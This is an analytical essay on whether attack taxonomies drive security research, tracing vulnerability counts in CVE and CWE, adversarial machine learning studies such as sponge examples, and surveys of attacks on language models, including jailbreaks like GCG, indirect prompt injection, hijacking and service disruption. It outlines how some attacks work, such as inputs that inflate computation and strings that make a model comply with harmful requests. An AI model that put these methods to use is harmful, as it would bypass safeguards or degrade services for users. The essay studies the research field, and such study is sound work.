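Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, looked at the papers cited by surveys of AI security and found few on attacks or defences before about 2016. The number then grew quickly. NIST published the first draft of its taxonomy in October 2019, too late to have started that growth. The academic grid of attacks on machine learning had been available since 2006, but no comparable boom followed it. This evidence shows only the order of events. Neural networks also became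 far more useful in those years, which would have drawn researchers to their faults with or without a famous paper.

Ease of experimentation may also explain which attacks researchers study. Anyone can download MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, train a small model on it with an ordinary computer, and see at a glance whether an altered 3 still looks like a 3. Studying an attack on a bank's fraud detector requires data that the bank will not share. This difference has probably favoured evasion attacks on images, but the argument is based more on plausibility than on measurement.

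The evidence on ease of testing is better for ordinary software. A researcher can make a first check for SQL injection by typing a single quotation mark into a form and watching for an error. Christey and Martin thought that such easy tests, together with the many free web programs written by inexperienced programmers, let beginners find large numbers of flaws. SQL injection rose from 0.4 per cent of reported flaws in 2001 to 13.6 per cent in 2006, and cross-site scripting rose from 2.2 to 18.5 per cent. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, fell from 19.5 to 7.8 per cent, although the number of them reported each year nearly doubled. Criminals may also have affected the figures. Reports of one type of flaw in programs written in PHP, a web programming language, rose from 96 to 913 in one year, probably because attackers were using it to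 take over web servers.

Researchers also look for what they have the skills and tools to find. Integer overflows, a subtle mistake in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it, made up 1.2 per cent of all the flaws in 2006 but 4.7 per cent of those in advisories from operating-system makers. SQL injection's share was 13.6 per cent overall and 1.6 per cent in those advisories. Christey and Martin pointed to expert researchers, who tend to study widely used software, as an explanation for the integer overflows. Everyone had access to the same published categories, so the categories alone cannot explain why the two mixes differ. Differences in the software might, since many programs supplied with an operating system don't use a database.

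Format-string flaws are a clearer example of the influence of tools. A researcher with a program's source code can find candidates by searching for a few functions such as "printf". Without the source code, the researcher has to reverse-engineer the compiled program, which few know how to do. These flaws appeared more often in the advisories of open-source vendors than in those of closed-source vendors, as one would expect if ease of searching mattered.

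### One researcher and a script

Steve Christey returned to these counts six years later with a different Martin, Brian Martin, who helped maintain a separate database of flaws. In *Buying Into the Bias*, Christey and Martin (2013) described four biases and complained that analysts treated such databases as a picture of software security, when the databases reflect what people happened to look for and report.

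Selection bias comes from researchers' choice of software, methods and types of flaw, and from the limited number of sources that database staff can watch. Publication bias comes from what people release. One prominent researcher published many flaws in industrial control systems, then began keeping the details private to give a new business an advantage. Someone counting reports might have concluded that interest in these systems was falling.

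Abstraction bias comes from how a database numbers flaws. One database may group ten flaws under a single number while another numbers each separately, so a class can gain or lose share with no change in research. Measurement bias covers mistakes in checking and rating a flaw, such as giving a vague report the highest severity score.

Christey and Martin's best example concerns symbolic links, or symlinks, which are files that point to other files. If a program saves temporary data under a predictable name in a folder that every user can write to, an attacker can first put a link there with that name, pointing to an important file. The program then overwrites that file. They reported that in August 2008 a single researcher, using "rudimentary, yet effective" methods, caused a large spike in reports of this flaw.

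They did not name the researcher, but the date and method fit Dmitry Oboukhov, whose message of 24 August appears in Debian's *The possibility of attack with the help of symlinks* (2008). Debian is a free operating system with thousands of packages. Oboukhov ran a script over the executable scripts in every package for the next release, sorted the results by hand, and listed 81 packages as suspect, apologizing in advance for mistakes. At least twenty of them received CVE numbers, according to a list of the findings kept by Gentoo, a similar project. By comparison, there were 31 symlink entries in all of 2006.

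At least one result was disputed. Steve Langasek, a Debian developer, rejected the report on the initramfs-tools package because the script runs in a setting with only one user, where nobody else can plant a link. According to Gentoo, that package also got a CVE number, so a count of CVE entries for 2008 would include a flaw that Langasek had dismissed as impossible to exploit.

MITRE's analysts already had a category for symlink flaws years earlier. The yearly count dropped from 87 in 2005 to 31 in 2006, and the 2007 analysis could not establish whether programmers had improved or researchers had lost interest. Oboukhov's results suggest that lack of interest was at least part of the reason, since a crude script still found dozens of candidates in one operating system. The category stayed the same through the drop and the later spike, and the new factor in the spike was one person searching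 with a script.

Gentoo's developers, who had the list and a link to the script, then followed up by opening 14 reports on their own packages, and came across a different symlink flaw in one of them.

Oboukhov's case is about the clearest support for the view that taxonomies record research already under way, but it has limits. He knew what a symlink attack was, presumably because others had already named and described it. Also, a script can produce dozens of flaw reports in days, while a research paper takes months, so one person can distort a count of CVE entries much more easily than a count of papers.

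### Why attack papers outnumber defence papers

Ease of publishing is the remaining rival cause, and Zhang gives the most detailed account of it. The study starts from 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers, which are surveys published at security conferences to organise existing research on a subject. Zhang labelled each work in their bibliographies as attack or defence according to its main contribution, excluding benchmarks, taxonomies and unclear cases. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

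Zhang also counted attack and defence papers in 21 other surveys. The ratio of attacks to defences could be calculated for 15 of them and averaged 2.15 to 1. Averaging the ratios exaggerates the share of attacks. For example, if one survey has twice as many attacks as defences and another has half as many, their ratios average 1.25 to 1, even though the two surveys together may contain equal numbers of each. The 15 surveys combined contain 627 attack papers and 374 defence papers, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1.

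The balance between attack and defence varied greatly by subject. The table lists the five most attack-heavy and the three most defence-heavy of the 16 systematization papers.

| Subject of the survey | Attack papers cited | Defence papers cited | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box attacks (queries only) | 172 | 5 | 34.4 |
| Inferring private training data | 45 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Membership inference (was this record in the training data?) against language models | 43 | 8 | 5.4 |
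| Copying a neural network by measuring the hardware it runs on | 70 | 16 | 4.4 |
| Tools for defeating facial recognition | 48 | 13 | 3.7 |
| Guardrails against jailbreaks | 35 | 58 | 0.6 |
| Certified robustness (mathematical guarantees against altered inputs) | 19 | 162 | 0.1 |
| Linear models that protect the privacy of their training data | 0 | 31 | 0.0 |

Zhang points out that all five attack-heavy surveys are organised around a specific attack class, and the three defence-heavy ones around a kind of defence. The overall ratio therefore depends heavily on which surveys are in the sample. Counting duplicates, the 16 bibliographies contain about 1.4 attacks per defence. Removing the survey of black-box attacks lowers the ratio to 1.1, and also removing the survey of certified robustness raises it to 1.5.

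Zhang explains the surplus of attacks mainly by incentives. An attack paper only has to show one system failing once, possibly in conditions that suit the attacker. But reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and data sets, against attackers who know about it and adapt, without making the system perform much worse. Every new model also gives attackers something new to try, and papers on membership inference against language models surged after the GPT models came out. A working defence may need redesigned hardware that no university laboratory can ship. Companies that have defences may keep them secret, another form of publication bias that would make the literature look short of defences even if plenty were in use.

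The best support for this explanation comes from comparing conferences. In Zhang's sample, security venues published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, while AI venues published 332 and 297. Four large AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) leaned slightly towards defence. Computer-vision conferences were the exception among AI venues, with 4.6 to 17 attack papers per defence paper, which Zhang attributes to the long influence of work on adversarial examples.

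Researchers in all these communities can read the same taxonomies, so something else must explain the differences between them. The cause could be the reviewers, or it could be where authors choose to submit, since people who like breaking things may prefer security conferences. Zhang does not have the figures on rejected papers that would help to settle this.

The incentives may explain why there are more papers on attacks than on defences, but the dispute about taxonomies is over which attacks get studied. Incentives could explain growth in evasion research relative to poisoning research only if evasion papers were easier to publish, and Zhang does not compare attack classes in this way. Counting the papers in each class would not show which are easier to publish either, since a class could be large for other reasons.

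### Why the pattern suits both sides

Supporters of the steering view could take the attack-heavy surveys as evidence. Once "membership inference" is a recognised class, they could argue, it is a ready-made task, and the obvious next paper is a better membership inference attack. Supporters of the record view can reply that attack papers had already accumulated because they were easy to publish, and that the survey came afterwards. Both explanations would lead to a survey that is named after an attack and mostly covers attacks, so a bibliography collected afterwards cannot show which is right.

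Part of the pattern may have nothing to do with either account, because what a survey cites depends on its subject. Two of Zhang's additional surveys deal with membership inference and came out about a year apart. The one on attacks cites 64 attack papers and 35 defence papers, while the one on defences cites 17 attack papers and 54 defence papers. The field's focus had not reversed in a year, so the difference comes from the surveys' subjects. Likewise, the survey of black-box attacks is about mistakes in evaluating those attacks, a subject that gives little reason to cite defences. Zhang concedes that such counts can reflect how survey authors present a field more than what the field produces.

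### When newcomers learn from the record

Supporters of the steering view can accept most of this and still object that a record of past research can influence new research once people start learning from it. Vassilev and colleagues offer their terms and definitions as "a starting point for understanding and aligning on key concepts", with a glossary for readers who are not experts, a group that would include new doctoral students. Even Christey and Martin, in their 2013 account of selection bias, imagine a researcher who looks only for "a handful of the most common vulnerability types". That researcher quite possibly learned which types are common from a published count. Christey and Martin also complained that organisations used bad statistics to justify security spending, which is another way for a record to influence later decisions.

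Let *q* again be the share of papers that an attack class would get without the taxonomy, and let *r* be its share in the taxonomy, which accurately records earlier research. Suppose newcomers write a fraction *n* of next year's papers and choose topics in the taxonomy's proportions, while everyone else chooses topics as they would without it. The class then gets a share *p* = (1 − *n*)*q* + *n r* of the papers, so this feedback from the taxonomy changes its share by *p* − *q* = *n*(*r* − *q*).

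Suppose evasion accounted for 60 per cent of past papers, and new dangers elsewhere would have cut its share to 40 per cent. If newcomers write 30 per cent of papers and divide their attention as the taxonomy records past work, evasion ends up with 46 per cent. An accurate taxonomy has then raised evasion's share by six percentage points. If evasion's share would have stayed at 60 per cent anyway, the taxonomy has no effect. An accurate taxonomy would therefore influence research most when researchers had good reason to move on, by slowing them down.

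It is unclear whether newcomers behave like this. The report's wording shows what NIST hoped for, but it doesn't show what students do with the report. A student may well take a topic from a supervisor who has never read it.

The feedback account at least makes predictions that a pure record view does not. After a taxonomy comes out, newcomers' topics should shift towards its proportions more than established researchers' topics do, and the shift should be greatest among newcomers who used the taxonomy in a course. If newcomers and established researchers shift by similar amounts, a common cause, such as a new kind of AI system, is the more likely explanation.

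A stronger test would use arbitrary editorial decisions, such as limiting a list to ten attacks. The attacks ranked tenth and eleventh may be almost equally serious and equally well studied beforehand. If the tenth regularly gained papers afterwards and the eleventh did not, the list would be a plausible cause. Whoever ran the comparison would have to classify all the papers by content under one fixed scheme. Otherwise, researchers who had only adopted a newly listed term for work they were already doing would appear to have switched topics.

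## Where research attention has gone in adversarial machine learning

If naming an attack class attracts research to it, a named class with very few papers should gain more over time. The 2006 academic taxonomy included availability attacks, but those that make a neural network slow or expensive to run did not appear until 2020.

### The grid of 2006

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes. Influence separates causative attacks, which tamper with the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe the system after training. Specificity runs from targeted attacks, aimed at one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate ones. Security violation separates attacks on integrity, which get something harmful past the system, from attacks on availability. Two options on each axis give eight cells. The paper's running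 example was an intrusion detector, a program that watches network traffic and labels it normal or hostile.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Let one chosen intrusion through | Cause enough errors to make the system useless for one person or service |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Let at least one intrusion through | Cause enough errors to make the whole system useless |
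| Exploratory, targeted | Find an intrusion, from a small set, that the system already lets through | Find a set of inputs that the system gets wrong |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Find any intrusion that the system already lets through | No separate entry |

In this grid, Barreno and colleagues define an availability attack as one that causes so many misclassifications, both false positives and false negatives, that the system becomes "effectively unusable". An attacker might teach the detector to reject so many legitimate connections that the administrator switches it off. The definition does not cover an attack that makes each answer take six seconds but leaves every answer correct.

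The paper also covers the two types of availability attack unequally. It explains causative attacks with examples, but its account of the attack model mentions exploratory ones only in a single table entry.

Researchers soon began studying the causative half of the taxonomy. In 2008 members of the same group showed that a small amount of planted email could make SpamBayes, a popular spam filter, useless. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 paper on a kind of classifier common at the time, uses the group's terms and defines poisoning as a causative attack. But the reason it gives for studying poisoning is based on how real systems collect data. Attackers can seldom reach an existing training database, but they can often supply new data.

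Exploratory availability attacks remained rare. By 2010 the Berkeley researchers had looked for published attacks to put in each cell, and for this one they found little except ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic whether or not it runs a learning system. They also suggested an attack that would fit. Some spam filters had begun to analyse images, which takes much longer than analysing text, so an attacker could delay everyone's messages by sending a flood of emails with images. This is close to a modern energy-latency attack, but researchers seem not to have pursued the idea for about a decade.

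That decade counts against the view that taxonomies steer researchers by revealing gaps, because the cell already had a name, a published remark that it was nearly empty, and a suggested starting idea. Privacy attacks, by contrast, had no column in the 2006 grid, yet membership inference, which dates from 2017, soon had dozens of attack papers. Other schemes included privacy by then, so this doesn't prove that a class of attack can attract research without a category, but it suggests that having a cell in the grid matters less than whatever made membership inference attractive.

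### Sponge examples

In June 2020, *Sponge Examples*, by Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, described inputs that make a neural network use more time and energy. Two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of computation. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed dictionary, and more tokens mean more computation. The word "Athazagoraphobia" takes 4 tokens. With one letter mistyped it takes 7, and a string of the same length that alternates letters and slashes takes 16. Inputs can also exploit the hardware. Many chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that leaves fewer zeros inside the network takes more energy to process.

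A genetic algorithm found such inputs without access to the model's internals. It measured the time or energy that each input in a batch took, kept the ones that took the most, combined and altered those, and repeated the process. Language models often took about 30 times as much time and energy as usual on these inputs. One 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from about a millisecond to six seconds. Image models slowed down much less.

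Shumailov and colleagues present the idea as a gap in a classification. Security specialists traditionally divide their subject into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Shumailov and colleagues say that known attacks on machine learning targeted the first two, then ask, "So what about the third leg of the security triad". A slide from their talk puts "A large taxonomy of confidentiality and integrity attackers" beside the question "What about availability?" They had noticed that NIST's draft taxonomy, published eight months earlier, mentioned availability without giving an example of an attack.

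This is about the best example of gap-finding in the field, but the evidence is the paper's introduction, and people usually write introductions after they have results. The paper's discussion of hardware suggests another route to the idea. Engineers had designed chips for average efficiency, and the Spectre flaw had recently shown that such optimisations can create openings for attackers. Someone who started from the hardware could have added the triad later. If a taxonomy did prompt the work, it was probably not the 2006 grid, which *Sponge Examples* doesn't cite. It does cite two later overviews that classify attacks, as well as NIST's draft. Nicolas Papernot, who co-wrote *Sponge Examples*, had co-written one of the overviews in 2016.

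Other researchers had similar ideas at about the same time. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche et al., 2025) lists 25 attacks of this kind, the earliest from 2020. One of the earliest, ILFO, targets networks that reduce computation by skipping layers on easy inputs. It appeared at a computer-vision conference in the same month as the first version of *Sponge Examples*, so neither is likely to have inspired the other. We would expect this timing if energy-saving networks had recently become common enough to be worth attacking. Their rarity before then would also help explain why the cell stayed empty.

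The list has two attacks published in 2020, two in 2021, six in 2022, eight in 2023, five in 2024 and two in early 2025. *Sponge Examples* is counted under 2021, the year a conference published it. The new name may have contributed to the rise, but a striking result against a commercial service would have attracted imitators under any name.

At least one follow-up to *Sponge Examples* looks like an attempt to fill a gap in a taxonomy. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) moved the attack from the finished model to the training stage, so that the model would waste energy on every input. They say they were the first to do this. Two of them, Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, had written the other overview that *Sponge Examples* cites, so they knew the standard categories well. But they also had long experience of attacking models, and might have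 tried this without a taxonomy. Work on energy attacks has continued with *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), which covers attacks on spiking networks, a type of network that computes with brief pulses to save power.

The targets that later researchers chose are harder to explain by categories. Of the 24 other attacks that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list, 21 are against computer vision, although *Sponge Examples* had found language models far more vulnerable. Sixteen of those 21 used ImageNet or CIFAR-10, two public image collections that evasion researchers had used for years. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues point out that many evasion methods work for energy-latency attacks once the attacker changes the quantity to maximise. Researchers seem to have pursued the new goal with their existing tools. A different survey might have found more work on language, but this one gives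 no sign that researchers focused on the targets that the attack harmed most.

Availability attacks, like cross-site request forgery in CWE, had a category for years while few researchers studied them. A named category might still encourage research once a good target and a first result exist, but evidence about the order of events cannot show whether it does.

### Evasion and images

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) read all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Evasion featured in 52 per cent of the papers, and 63 per cent reported experiments on images. Only 5 per cent dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 89 per cent covered only neural networks.

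These figures predate the boom in research on language models, so they are out of date, but they are still useful because the sample covers the years around NIST's first draft. The slight majority for evasion roughly matches its prominence in the standard taxonomies. The preference for images has no counterpart in those taxonomies, because the standard attack classes do not depend on the kind of data. The 2006 grid was built around an intrusion detector, so if it had set the field's direction, intrusion detection should have had more than a 5 per cent share.

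Sorting research by type of data can reveal neglect that sorting by attack class can miss. Banks and hospitals depend heavily on tables, such as records of transactions or patients' test results. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) searched for attacks on models that read tables and found 53 studies. The four conferences in Apruzzese and colleagues' sample published 64 attack papers in three years. The comparison is rough, because Dyrmishi and colleagues searched only for evasion attacks.

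Tables are also harder to attack convincingly than images. A slightly altered pixel still leaves a valid image, but a small change to a table may leave a loan applicant's total debt unequal to the sum of the separate debts, which a simple check would catch. This difficulty is unrelated to taxonomies and could account for much of the neglect of tables.

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) covered a longer period in *FRAME*. They collected papers from 2010 onwards to build a database of published attacks for a tool that ranks the risks to an AI system. Computer vision accounted for 56 per cent of the publications. Attacks on integrity made up more than 80 per cent of the records and attacks on availability 4 per cent. Attacks on availability had a larger share in research on networks (14 per cent) and cybersecurity (7 per cent), where denial of service has long been a concern. In research on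 language, attacks on integrity made up 94 per cent and most of the rest concerned privacy.

The way Shapira and colleagues built the database could have exaggerated this imbalance:

- They searched with the names of attack types, such as "evasion attack" and "poisoning attack". A paper on an attack without an established name would have been harder to find.
- They counted records, and one paper can produce several. A paper that tests an attack with and without knowledge of the model, on both pictures and text, produces four.
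- A language model extracted the records. The authors checked 50 by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. Errors at anything like that rate in recording the attacker's goal could change a share of 4 per cent considerably.

The 4 per cent figure also depends on how availability is defined. Shapira and colleagues' examples of harm to availability involve wasted time and energy. The 2006 definition includes poisoning that ruins a model's overall accuracy, and counting those attacks would probably raise the figure.

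Researchers use even the most familiar labels inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues compared what several papers meant by a "white-box" attacker. In one, the attacker knows the model and its training data. In another, the attacker knows the model but not the data, a setting that a third paper calls "gray-box". This inconsistency makes it hard to interpret Shapira and colleagues' finding that 52 per cent of attacks are white-box, and it weakens the idea that standard attacker types determine researchers' assumptions.

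### Attacks on language models

The largest recent count is *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), who work at Palo Alto Networks, a security company. They took 932 papers from 2023 through the first half of 2026 and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to list every attack on a deployed language model that each paper discussed. They then merged duplicates and sorted the remaining 2,521 attacks into their own taxonomy of 507 attack types.

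They grouped the types by the attacker's goal. "Safety bypass" is roughly jailbreaking, "hijacking" means making the model take an unauthorised action, "exfiltration" means extracting private information, and "service disruption" is their name for availability attacks. The four groups come from STRIDE, a checklist of threats that software designers have used for many years. Service disruption corresponds to denial of service in STRIDE.

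Safety bypass accounts for 84 per cent of the attack mentions that could be classified. Its share of distinct attacks fell from 92 per cent in the second half of 2023 to 74 per cent in the first half of 2026, while hijacking rose from 5 to 16 per cent. The number of attacks grew in all four groups, so researchers added new topics without abandoning jailbreaks. The spread of agents is an obvious explanation, because a model without tools gives an attacker little to hijack. The change was gradual, so OWASP's list for agents, published in December 2025, came too late to have started it. OWASP's earlier lists for language models might have contributed.

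Service disruption appears in 49 papers and jailbreaking in 712. Some service-disruption attacks are severe. According to Iyer and colleagues, one makes reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens as usual while still answering correctly. Another cuts a service to 1 per cent of its normal capacity with five requests a minute.

Iyer and colleagues think research on service disruption is expanding quickly, because papers present 34 per cent of the service disruption attacks they mention as new, compared with 22 per cent for jailbreaking. But the difference may arise because hundreds of papers mention the same few famous jailbreaks, and each repeat mention lowers the percentage of new attacks. A class with no famous attacks would have a high percentage even if it were barely growing.

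The corpus has other weaknesses. It comes from a database run by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language models and does not publish its criteria for including papers. Iyer and colleagues checked the database's coverage against an independent survey, which cited 26 attack papers that should have qualified. The database had 8 of them. They say their taxonomy still includes the techniques from the other 18, because papers in the database mention them. The omissions therefore affect the counts but not the list of attack types.

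They also argue that if the database favours well-studied topics, the rest must be even more neglected than their figures suggest. But if the database has too many jailbreak papers, the real share of work on other attacks is higher than they report, not lower. Gemini may have added to this error, since it missed 9 of the 85 attacks in a sample that an expert checked, and all 9 were lesser known.

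### What citations can show

Citation counts are an imperfect measure of a taxonomy's influence because researchers cite taxonomies for several reasons. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* cites the Berkeley group's work for its terms, and separately as an earlier study of poisoning. Shumailov and colleagues cite NIST's draft partly to point out what it lacks. Of these three reasons, only the last suggests that a taxonomy affected the choice of topic, but a citation index would count them all alike. Many citations have even less to do with the research. Iyer and colleagues, drawing on a 2019 study, report that bare references make up 58 per cent of citations in computer science papers.

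No study appears to have examined why researchers cite attack taxonomies. Someone could find out by reading a sample of citing papers and recording whether each cites the taxonomy for background, for a definition or to justify its topic. Without that evidence, a large citation total shows only that a taxonomy is well known.

The corpus on language models gives a rough equivalent of a citation count for individual attacks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is mentioned most often, appearing in 376 papers under 29 names. It automatically searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. AutoDAN, which generates more natural-looking jailbreaks, appears in 259 papers under 11 names. Many of these names may be little more than abbreviations and spelling differences. Even so, GCG became the most mentioned attack in the corpus without a settled name, which is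 weak evidence against the idea that an attack needs one to attract research.

### Neglect depends on the taxonomy

Iyer and colleagues also examined benchmarks, the standard sets of tests for comparing attacks and defences. They crossed their four targets with six techniques, distinguished by the defence each one gets around, to make 24 cells. The table gives the number of attack types in each cell, with an asterisk where at least one benchmark tests that combination.

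| Target | Direct instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images or sound | Indirect injection | Model internals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78* | 108* | 125* | 53* | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| Hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45* | 0 | 68 |
| Exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0* | 13 | 35 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |

HarmBench accounts for the four asterisks in the top row, and two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, account for the other two. Both agent benchmarks use indirect injection, which is prompt injection through outside material that the model reads. Three more jailbreak benchmarks added no new cells.

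The benchmarks cover the six cells marked with an asterisk, or 25 per cent of the 24 cells in the grid. But those six cells contain 409 of the 507 attack types (78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0), or about 81 per cent. The benchmarks therefore miss three quarters of the possible attacks if one counts cells, but only about a fifth if one counts types.

Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, arguing that a class may have few types because nobody has studied it. This is reasonable, but it gives a cell with one type the same weight as a cell with 125. Counting types is flawed too, because it treats every type in a cell as tested if a benchmark tests any of them. HarmBench, for example, has 18 attack methods, but its four cells contain 364 types. It covers two of those cells, direct instructions and images or sound, with only a few methods each. Leaving those two out reduces its coverage to 17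 per cent of cells and 55 per cent of types.

The cell for exfiltration by indirect injection has no attack types, and Iyer and colleagues describe it as absent from the literature, but two benchmarks cover it. One of them, InjecAgent, has 544 test cases with hidden instructions meant to steal data, so the literature does include these attacks.

The contradiction arises because the paper sorts attack types and benchmarks by different rules. Each attack type had to go into a single cell, and an attack that works by making the model act counts as hijacking. An agent tricked into emailing somebody's medical records is both taking an unauthorised action and leaking information, so its type could easily end up under hijacking. For the agent benchmarks, the paper found no matching types for individual attacks and classified the benchmarks by the attacker's goal, which put the same sort of attack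 under exfiltration. Two experts who classified a sample by hand also disagreed about such attacks, choosing different cells for 6 of the 15 that involved disclosing information, including one that extracts documents from a model's reference files.

The finding that the service disruption row is entirely untested is sturdier because it doesn't depend on how the techniques are divided, though it does depend on how the rows are defined. If service disruption were combined with hijacking, as attacks on the system around the model, the grid would have three rows and 18 cells. The same six covered cells would then make up 33 per cent, and no row would be empty. Service disruption has its own row because STRIDE has an entry for denial of service, so a taxonomy made this gap visible, as supporters of the gap-finding view would expect.

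The finding also applies only to the six benchmarks the authors chose, four of which are about jailbreaks. They cite *BenchOverflow*, a 2026 paper on measuring excessively long outputs from language models, as evidence of a service disruption attack. But from its title, it seems to be a benchmark for one of the cells they describe as untested.

This report defines a neglected class by comparing its share of attention with its share of importance, and both shares depend on a taxonomy. Service disruption appears in 49 of the 863 papers that discuss relevant attacks, or 5.7 per cent. If the four targets are equally important, each deserves 25 per cent of the attention, and service disruption gets less than a quarter of what it deserves. If importance follows the number of attack types, service disruption deserves about 5 per cent and gets slightly more. Neither estimate of importance measures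 the harm that these attacks do.

A taxonomy cannot show that an attack it leaves out is neglected. Iyer and colleagues set aside 414 types of attack on the training stage, so their grid cannot show whether poisoning is neglected. The 2006 grid could not have shown a shortage of research on privacy. Anyone who claims that taxonomies cause neglect has to measure that neglect with some taxonomy, preferably not the one they think caused it.

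### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build and defend AI systems offer a measure of importance from outside the research literature, though they measure concern rather than damage. In one survey summarised by Apruzzese and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues found in 2020 that poisoning was the main concern among 28 companies. At about the same time, 52 per cent of the papers at the leading security conferences featured evasion. Researchers and companies evidently had different priorities, but the companies' answers are a weak guide to the real danger because most participants did not know how to respond.

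Later surveys found little concern about any of the standard classes. Many developers told Boenisch and colleagues in 2021 that they had never thought about securing their models. When Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners in 2022 about defences against these attacks, the general reaction was "Why do so?" That year, the head of AI at the security company Sophos asked why his firm should prioritise adversarial examples when its detectors already missed many attacks that were more common.

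They may have had good reason to be unconcerned. Apruzzese and colleagues found little evidence of adversarial examples in real attacks. When they examined 100 phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector, they saw simple tricks that were unlikely to have come from the mathematical methods in research papers. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30 per cent of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples, all standard classes from the research literature.

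Researchers often judge attacks on detectors by the number of queries the attacker sends, but a 2021 phishing contest showed how this measure can mislead. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they got past seven detectors. The winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but it had two people and finished on day 42, partly because they waited to see how others did. A single person came third with 608 queries and finished on day 12. A criminal would probably care more about the labour than about the extra 288 queries.

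Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for a 2024 paper and, according to Iyer and colleagues' summary, found that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they would in practice. Practitioners and researchers may therefore disagree more about what attackers can do than about which class of attack deserves attention. Shifting papers from evasion to poisoning would not correct researchers' assumptions about access.

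Newer expert opinion on language models is closer to the benchmark audit. The experts who voted on OWASP's 2026 list put unbounded consumption, which overlaps heavily with service disruption, among their ten leading risks. Their vote supports the view that the empty row in the benchmark grid matters.

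## Which came first, the category or the research

If taxonomies start research, their entries should usually appear before the papers on those attacks. In the histories below, people had already been studying an attack, sometimes for years, when it got its entry, so the entry cannot have started the work. It could still have influenced which problems researchers chose next. The hardware entries in CWE are the best place to look for that influence, because several research groups have explained how they picked targets from them.

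### Format string bugs

C programs often print text with a function called "printf". Its first input is a template, or format string, with markers that show where to insert values. If a programmer passes a user's text as the template, the user can include their own markers. Some markers read the program's memory and one writes to it, so an attacker may be able to take over the program.

| Date | Event |
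|---|---|
| December 1990 | Barton Miller and colleagues describe one such bug, which crashes a Unix program |
| September 1999 | Tymm Twillman reports a way to exploit one in ProFTPD, a file server |
| June 2000 | Hackers publish an attack that takes over WU-FTPD, another file server |
| September 2000 | Tim Newsham explains the whole class in a paper called *Format String Attacks* |
| August 2001 | Academics present tools that detect or block the attacks |
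| July 2006 | MITRE includes the class in a draft of CWE, where it is now CWE-134 |

Miller's team was studying reliability when they found their bug by feeding random characters to Unix programs. They explained the crash but didn't present it as a way to break in. This probably wasn't for lack of a category, since a 1976 taxonomy of operating system flaws already had a class for programs that fail to check their inputs, and a format string bug would have fitted it. The change in 2000 was that somebody demonstrated a serious attack on widely used software.

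Academics had tools against format string attacks five years before CWE had an entry for them. MITRE's staff were labelling format string bugs in CVE during those years, but the bugs' share of reports fell from about 3 per cent in 2001 to about 1 per cent in 2006, according to Christey and Martin's 2007 analysis. The yearly number of format string reports did not fall, but reports of web flaws grew much faster.

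MITRE notes in CWE-134 that researchers have neglected format strings in languages other than C. SEI's commenters wanted NIST to mark gaps like this, and the note may have led somebody to study those languages. Such effects will be easier to check in future. Since CWE 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026, "Research Gap" notes can carry a date (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026), so anyone could compare papers published before and after MITRE marked a gap.

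### Spectre and Meltdown

Processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need and starting on them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but this discarded work, called transient execution, can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. An attacker can sometimes work out secret data by measuring how quickly the cache responds. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks of this kind that affected nearly every modern processor.

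Most of the later dates in the table come from MITRE's *News & Events* (2020) and from a blog post by Constable, a researcher at Intel.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | Researchers disclose Spectre and Meltdown |
| May 2019 | Academics publish RIDL, a related attack |
| October 2019 | MITRE announces that it is exploring hardware entries for CWE |
| January 2020 | Intel researchers argue in public for such entries |
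| February 2020 | MITRE releases CWE 4.0, with 30 hardware weaknesses |
| End of 2021 | Intel proposes a new entry for transient execution |
| September 2022 | MITRE asks Intel to expand the proposal into several entries |
| August 2023 | Daniel Moghimi publishes Downfall, another related attack |
| February 2024 | MITRE adds four entries on transient execution |

The disclosure itself was enough to attract researchers. CyberScoop's *Intel pushes for hardware-specific additions to vulnerability taxonomy*, from January 2020, reports that it led more specialists to hunt for hardware flaws while CWE still had no hardware section. Individual flaws received CVE numbers as usual. At least a dozen processor flaws were public by the time the four entries appeared. MITRE's *CWE-1421*, the entry that covers Meltdown, reproduces a Linux printout naming twelve, although not all of them leak data.

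MITRE also describes in that entry two ways academics have found such flaws, neither of which requires a list of weaknesses. Some read patent filings, in which chipmakers describe their designs. Others ran many automatically generated tests on processors.

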